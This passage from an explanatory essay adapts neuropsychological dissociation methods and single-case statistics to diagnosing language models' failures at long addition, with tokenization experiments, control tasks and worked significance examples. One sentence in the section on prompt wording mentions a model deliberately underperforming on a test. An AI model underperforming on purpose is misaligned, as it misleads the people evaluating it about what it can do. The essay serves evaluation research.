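All the firm predictions held. Unlike ablation, this method doesn't require anyone to find the part and remove it cleanly. It can also correct a theory. Invented words that sound like the target are supposed to come from the second stage, but a model without that stage produced them on many of the same pictures as patients did. Yang and colleagues suggest that these errors depend partly on how hard a picture is to name. That is plausible, but difficulty could also explain the other matches, since a stethoscope is hard for both patients and the model to name. The contrast between "dog" and "mat"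 errors is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap (0.17 to 0.46 and about −0.04 to 0.26).

The method depends on the part really being absent. English spelling carries a lot of information about sound. Honarmand and colleagues interpret their model's trouble with "beaf" as a deficit in handling sounds, but on Yang and colleagues' account, a model of this kind has no ability to handle sounds in the first place. Perhaps a model can learn enough about sound from spelling to judge "beaf", but not enough to produce "mat" for "cat" as patients do.

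Similar reasoning could apply to number facts. HM's poor memory for times tables may have come from difficulty storing the sounds of words. If a model trained only on text had the same profile, the profile would have to have a different cause.

### Working back from errors to damage

An earlier study by the same group, *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether the cause of errors can be inferred from the errors themselves. The group damaged LLaVA in 4,840 ways, varying which of its 40 layers were damaged, the share of units changed and the amount of noise added. They then trained a second network to infer the damage from LLaVA's responses.

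The second network identified the exact layer 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers 77.6% of the time. It was better at estimating how many units had changed. When the researchers applied the estimated damage to a fresh copy of the model, the copy closely reproduced the original pattern of errors in 81.4% of cases. It did so about as often when the estimated layer was wrong as when it was right.

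A diagnosis can therefore reproduce the errors and still put the damage in the wrong place. This case was also unusually easy, because the only possible fault was noise in a single layer and the second network received extra information, such as the model's confidence in each answer. However, one in eleven of the settings changed no units at all, so there was no damaged layer to find. Someone investigating a commercial model's wrong sums does not start with a short list of possible faults.

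### Splitting numbers differently

A repair can narrow down the cause of a failure if it changes only one thing. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tried such a repair on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokens group digits in threes from the left. They inserted commas, so that 8302080 became 8,302,080 and the tokens lined up with thousands and millions. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

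In tests on GPT-3.5, other separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, even though commas are a familiar way to write numbers. Separators placed every three digits from the left did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra tokens.

Without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst when the answer had more digits than either number. It got only 8.25% of these sums right, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Such sums always involve a carry at the front, so it would be natural to blame carrying. Yet in the other sums, accuracy did not depend on how many carries there were. An example shows what the tokens do:

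| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 |
| Correct answer | 118, 315, 36 |

The first tokens add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the next pair. Only 118 fits into the first token of the answer, so the 3 starts the next one. The 3 is the answer's fourth digit, which is where GPT-3.5 went wrong.

GPT-3.5 also did almost as well when it rewrote the numbers with commas itself before adding them. Evidently it could add but could not reliably match the digits in the question to those in the answer. Written reasoning may help current models partly because it lets them regroup the digits before calculating.

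The problem may lie in producing the answer rather than in reading the question. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a model with single-digit tokens has to work out only the next digit of the answer, whereas a model with three-digit tokens has to produce three digits at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate these possibilities. It trains networks on three-digit sums and varies independently whether the question and the answer use whole numbers or single digits as tokens. Developers still split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while recent open GPT and Llama models have tokens of up to three digits.

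Adding commas to numbers can correct GPT-3.5's sums because the model had learned to add despite its tokens. In other cases, the tokens may affect what a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares networks that learned to add six-digit numbers. Those with three-digit tokens came to represent a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10, but those whose tokens mostly held an entire number did not. A fault in how a network reads numbers can therefore leave the rest of its arithmetic abnormal, and correcting the input later may not be enough.

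The way a model encodes numbers can produce a double dissociation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models that read numbers digit by digit with models that use one specially designed token for each number. One pair of models scored as follows (higher is better).

| Task | Digit by digit | One token per number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.93 |
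| Division | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Calculating a mean | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Each model clearly does better than the other on some task. The researchers made the models differ in how they encoded numbers, but someone who had only the scores might propose one mechanism for multiplication and another for calculating means.

### Training on mathematics alone

More training is a much less precise repair than a comma. If poor mathematics comes from a general weakness, we might expect training that fixes it to improve other abilities too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning, learning to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions token by token. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and training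 favoured those that reached the right answer. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning, such as code and science | Tests that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and at other reasoning. On the remaining tests, which included following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, one copy lost more than half its score and the other improved. The mathematical gains were similar, so they cannot explain these opposite changes. If we had seen only one copy, we might have concluded either that mathematics competes with language or that it supports language, depending on which copy we saw.

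The likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards everything in the example solutions, including wording unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already tends to write. Huan and colleagues found that it changed word probabilities much less than imitation did, and mainly affected words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So".

Their measurements of internal activity fit this explanation less well. On the tests that need little reasoning, activity shifted by almost the same average amount in both copies, 38.2 and 36.9 on their scale, although the copies' test scores were far apart. Some of the ability that seemed lost may have been intact. The fine-tuned copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and a model that does not answer in the requested form can fail a test of something it knows. The mathematics problems ranged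 up to competition level, so the results may not carry over to training on long sums.

The experiment does show why residual normality is a risky assumption when all tasks share parameters. Training on one task changes parameters that the others use. In an extreme case, Gawin's small memory network got every sum in the table for adding 1 wrong after it learned to add 2. Reinforcement learning shows that such losses are avoidable, so whether the rest of a model is normal depends on how developers trained it.

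Good scores don't establish that a network's deficit has been repaired. Strock and colleagues trained the networks matched to children with learning disabilities for another 1,300 steps, and their accuracy rose above the level that the other children's networks had reached after 1,100 steps. But additions and subtractions still produced unusually similar activity in the networks given extra training, and their gain was as high as before.

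## How would the test be run on an AI system that fails at arithmetic?

The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers have used separately on patients, children and language models. Nobody seems to have tried the combination.

Suppose a model often gets the sum of two 40-digit numbers wrong when it writes only the answer. It may misread the digits. It may not know number facts such as 7 + 8 = 15, or it may know them but follow a faulty procedure, misaligning the numbers or carrying wrongly. It may have a sound procedure but be unreliable at anything with many steps. Or it may have seen too few long sums in training to learn how to do them. Accuracy on long sums can't separate these causes, because any of them can produce a wrong answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* recommends testing the operations within a task separately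 and also testing whether a model can combine them.

### Control tasks and predictions

Five further tasks would do most of the separating:

1. Copy a 40-digit number with a space between the digits. Without the spaces, a model with three-digit tokens could copy 830 by repeating one token, even if it had never learned that the middle digit is 3.
2. Answer the 100 single-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, then the same sums with a carried 1. Adding two numbers of any length requires no other facts.
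3. Add 40-digit numbers whose digits appear as words, in the style of "three four seven plus two three one". Each word usually has its own token, so the tokens do not group the digits.
4. Pair up the letters of two 40-letter strings. For the short strings QHTX and BMRW, the answer would be QB HM TR XW. This requires alignment but no arithmetic.
5. Carry out a procedure on letters that has as many steps as the sum has columns.

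The letter procedure needs the most care. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* uses a version in which the model replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet. Each replacement is independent of the others, whereas in addition a carry from one column affects the next. A closer match would make each step depend on the one before. For instance, the model could get two rows of letters and work from right to left, starting in the top row. It would take the next letter from the top row after a consonant and from the bottom row after a vowel.

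| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | P | L | A | N |
| Bottom row | S | T | U | D |
| Answer | P | T | A | N |

The A means the model has to use the bottom row for the T, and the T means it has to go back to the top row for the P. The model has to work out the whole chain before it writes the first letter, as it does with the carries in a sum.

The table shows the results expected from each cause. "Poor" means unusually poor compared with similar models, whatever the percentage. The last column shows results on long sums after the model has studied some worked examples.

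| Cause | Copying digits | Number facts | Sums in words | Aligning letters | Letter procedure | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Good | Small |
| Missing number facts | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Small |
| Faulty procedure for addition | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Small |
| General unreliability | Slightly poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Small |
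| Lack of exposure | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Large |

A faulty procedure and a lack of exposure differ only in the last column, because a lack of exposure is a distal cause and a faulty procedure may be the proximal cause it produces. No test of what the model can do now will separate them, but practice might. Diagnosis in children uses a similar idea. The American manual DSM-5, which Mammarella and colleagues cite, requires at least six months of difficulties despite help. Researchers could give the model and similar models the same few hundred worked sums as practice, then compare their gains on sums of lengths that the examples did not cover. The last column is the least certain, since enough training can probably repair almost any fault in addition.

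Real cases won't always match a row. GPT-3.5 could put commas into numbers by itself and then add them well, so it would probably have passed every control task and failed only ordinary sums. That pattern would suggest that the problem is how tokens divide numbers. A model that misaligned letters as well as digits would have trouble with position, which is fairly narrow but not specific to number. A model that did badly on sums written in words might just have trouble with the unusual format. Kisako and colleagues have a check for this, in which the model turns an expression into words, or words into an expression, without calculating anything.

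### Making the scores comparable

The long sums and the letter procedure should be about equally hard. Otherwise, a difference in performance between them could be a resource artefact. Matching the number of steps is not enough. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus*, the length at which a model got half its answers right ranged from 7 to 344 across 19 combinations of model and task.

Researchers should match the tasks' difficulty using a group of comparison models that excludes the model under investigation. If they instead chose lengths at which that model got half the items in each task right, they would equalize its scores and hide the deficit they were looking for.

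It is better to adjust the difficulty by changing the rule than by changing the length, because each step seems to become less reliable as the task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus* describes accuracy on a task of N steps with the formula

accuracy = e^(−βNα^(N − 1))

Here β is the error rate in a very short task, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with every added step. If α is 1, errors are independent and the rate stays the same. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. With invented values of 0.001 for β and 1.03 for α, accuracy would be 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100. With the same β and an α of 1, accuracy would be 95% at 50 steps and 90% at 100. Other formulas fitted the results about as well, but independent errors at a constant rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations.

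This result could be consistent with Bie and colleagues' finding that slips at borderline carries were roughly independent, although the two seem to conflict. Bie and colleagues compared sums with the same number of such carries, whereas the other study compared tasks of different lengths. Slips could be independent within a sum and still be more frequent in longer sums. A letter task of 20 steps would therefore be a poor guide to a model's reliability over 40 steps.

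Tasks that nearly every model gets right are also a problem. Suppose the comparison models average 99.5% on a test of 200 questions, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A model that scores 98% has made only three more mistakes than average, but it is three standard deviations below average and looks severely impaired. Leading models that reason in writing now add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, so researchers would have to give them much longer sums or have them answer without written reasoning. Single-digit facts will be too easy for almost any model, but researchers with access to a model's probabilities could measure how strongly it favours 15 over other answers to 7 + 8. This might reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in accuracy, as Charles's response times did.

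Each task also needs enough questions. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus* put ten problems in each prompt, and answers in the same reply tended to be right or wrong together. For some reasoning models, 100 answers contained only as much information as 24 to 48 independent ones. Putting one problem in each prompt avoids this. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which profiles language models' abilities in detail, found that estimates were often unreliable for abilities covered by fewer than ten questions.

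Researchers should repeat each task with several prompt wordings, since a deficit that appears with only one may have little to do with arithmetic. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts for their sums, and none significantly improved accuracy. When marking, they ignored commas and accepted any reply that contained the right number. Every task should have the same token limit and access to tools, and researchers should count unfinished replies separately. Even with these controls, a model may have the ability and still do badly, for instance because its training has taught it to answer quickly or to underperform on purpose.

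### Is the model's score unusually low?

Neuropsychologists often have one patient and a small group of healthy people for comparison. They used to treat the group's average and standard deviation as if these were exact, which made patients look more abnormal than they were. In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell popularised a test that allows for the uncertainty:

t = (x − mean) / (s √((n + 1) / n))

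Here x is the patient's score, and the mean and standard deviation s come from n comparison people. Researchers compare the result to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal curve when n is small. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that the resulting probability also estimates the proportion of the comparison population that would score lower than the patient.

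Suppose 12 comparison models average 70% on long sums with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model being tested scores 45%. Then t is −25 / (10 × 1.04), or −2.40, and about 1.8% of similar models should do worse. Treating the average and standard deviation as exact would give 0.6%. If overlapping training means the 12 models provide only as much information as about four independent ones, using 4 in the formula gives a t of −2.24 and a probability of 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. This correction is rough, because similarity among the models may also make the estimated standard deviation too small.

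The choice of comparison models matters as much as the formula. A small model from 2024 will look impaired at everything next to the leading models of late 2026. Mammarella and colleagues dealt with the same problem by comparing children only with others in the same school year. Size would be a natural equivalent for models, but developers of leading models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses release date instead.

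### Is the difference between tasks unusually large?

A low score on sums and a normal score on letters may look like a dissociation, but one score could be just below the threshold and the other just above it. In 2005 Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore proposed three criteria for what neuropsychologists call a classical dissociation:

1. The patient's score on one task is significantly low by Crawford and Howell's test.
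2. The score on the other task is not.
3. The difference between the two standardised scores is significantly larger than the differences in the comparison group.

A patient who is significantly poor at both tasks can still show a "strong" dissociation if the difference meets the third criterion. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* tested the criteria on simulated data. The first two alone often classified healthy people as having a dissociation, and adding the third made this rare.

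Rittmo and McIntosh illustrate this with DF, a patient with damage to the visual areas of her brain. She took part in a study of an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. When she judged size by sight, the illusion was 1.75 standard deviations weaker for her than the average for the 28 comparison people, which was just significant. When she judged size by touch and movement, it was only 0.78 standard deviations weaker than average. She therefore met the first two criteria. But she did not meet the third, because about 32% of healthy people would show at least as large a difference between the two conditions, in either direction.

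How unusual a difference is depends on how closely the two tasks correlate. If z₁ and z₂ are the standardised scores and ρ is the correlation, the size of the difference is

(z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2ρ)

The denominator is the standard deviation of such differences in the comparison population. In an invented example, a model scores −3 on long sums and −1 on the letter procedure, a difference of 2. The last two columns show how many comparison models would have a difference at least this large, in either direction. The first is calculated as if the comparison group's statistics were exact, and the second uses Crawford and Garthwaite's test with 12 comparison models.

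| Correlation between the tasks | Size of the difference, in standard deviations | Probability with exact statistics | Probability with 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.56 | 2.13 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.73 | 2.72 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 0.2% | 2% |

With 12 comparison models, a score of −3 is significantly low and a score of −1 is not, however strongly the two tasks are correlated. The model therefore always meets the first two criteria. It meets the third only if the correlation is strong, because a large gap between its scores is surprising when models that are good at sums are nearly always good at the letter procedure, but not when the two skills are mostly unrelated.

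The middle two correlations are averages from real benchmarks. Kearns reports 0.56 for a study of 29 models and 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's study of 591. Neither comes from these tasks, so researchers would have to measure the correlation between them.

The test for the third criterion becomes unreliable when both scores are extremely low. In one simulation described by Rittmo and McIntosh, it falsely indicated a dissociation in up to 35% of cases that were eight standard deviations below average on both tasks. They recommend a Bayesian version, which largely avoids this problem. That version would be the better choice for a model that scores far below its comparison group on everything.

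All these tests miss many real dissociations. Rittmo and McIntosh simulated a patient with a deficit of two standard deviations in one ability and none in another, with 29 people for comparison. The standard test detected the dissociation only 35% of the time. Adding more people helps little, because the main limit is how much healthy people differ from each other. Rittmo and McIntosh advise using several tasks for each ability, on more than one occasion, which is much easier with a model than with a patient. Researchers should also decide beforehand which differences matter. Five control tasks form ten pairs, and ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

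### A simulated population as the baseline

The difference test does not account for how researchers chose the model. If they chose it because it was bad at arithmetic, they should expect it to be less bad at other tasks, because an extreme score on one task usually goes with a less extreme score on another. They can estimate how much less extreme by simulating a population, as Mammarella and colleagues did for children.

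Researchers would base the imaginary models on the scores of as many real models as possible, leaving out near copies and the model under investigation. They would then pick the imaginary models that are as bad at long sums as that model and look at their other scores.

If scores are normally distributed, imaginary models that score −3 on sums will average −3ρ on the letter procedure, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

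| Correlation between the tasks | Average letter score of models with −3 on sums | Share of them that score −1 or better on letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 66% |
| 0.8 | −2.4 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the model in the invented example does slightly worse on letters than most models that are equally bad at sums, so its letter score is no evidence that its deficit is unusually narrow. At a correlation of 0.8, its letter score is surprisingly good for a model that bad at sums. The simulation is needed when scores are skewed or bunched near 100%, because these formulas would then be wrong.

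The baseline can also represent a theory. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out two extreme possibilities as equations. In one, a single general ability g accounts for everything that the tasks have in common:

score on a task = λ × g + random variation

The number λ is how strongly the task depends on g. In the second equation, each task has its own ability in place of g, and these abilities are uncorrelated. Researchers could simulate a population from each equation and see which produces profiles like the real model's more often. The second equation is implausible for benchmarks in general, because their scores correlate strongly, but it might still describe the variation in scores that remains after researchers allow for release date.

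Simulating a million models adds no information beyond what the real models provide, so if the correlations come from only a dozen models, the baseline will be unreliable however large the simulation is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treated a sample of more than 100 models as a requirement for its factor analysis, and a similar minimum would be sensible here.

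A baseline made from existing models also can't reveal a weakness that they all share. To find one, researchers would have to compare tasks within one model, for instance by checking whether it makes more errors per step in sums than in a letter procedure of the same length. That comparison is valid only if the two procedures are equally demanding, which is hard to establish without an independent standard.

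### What each result would justify

If the model does poorly on both long sums and the letter procedure, general unreliability is a plausible explanation. That would be a good reason to check its work on other long tasks, such as contracts and computer programs. The result would not prove that one fault causes both problems, because a model can have two separate faults.

Another useful test would be to split the work into shorter pieces. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus*, Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics and got half of them right at a length of about 80. When it worked on each string in two parts and then combined the results, that length rose to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. If a model's errors in long sums come from general unreliability, adding the digits in shorter blocks should also help, provided the model combines the blocks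 correctly. A model that doesn't know when to carry will make mistakes in the short blocks too.

If the model is poor at sums and normal at the letter procedure, and the difference meets the third criterion, general unreliability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But this single dissociation would not show that the model has a separate mechanism for number, or that its long contracts are reliable, since a contract requires much more than following a rule about letters.

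A second model with the opposite strengths and weaknesses would rule out a shortage of one general resource as the cause, provided each model clearly beats the other on one task. To find out whether the models differ in more than practice, researchers could train copies of one model on different amounts of arithmetic, or disable parts of each model and see whether the same parts matter.

If the system copied numbers poorly but did sums well when they were written in words, that would suggest a problem with reading digits, and rewriting the numbers would be an obvious repair to try. Failure to recall single-digit sums would be more surprising, because these are so common in text that a lack of examples could hardly explain it. Neither result would rule out a further fault in the procedure, which might become visible only after the first problem was fixed.

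If practice quickly brings the model up to the level of similar models, a lack of exposure is a reasonable explanation. The improvement alone doesn't prove it, because worked examples could also teach the model a way around some other fault. The evidence would be stronger if inspection showed that the original training text contained few long sums.

Finding no significant difference between tasks would establish very little, because these tests miss many real dissociations. Good scores on every task would not show that the model has learned addition in general, either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* illustrates this with "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so someone who tested only smaller numbers could not tell it from addition. Passing every test at 40 digits would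 show only that the model can add numbers of about that length in the formats tested.
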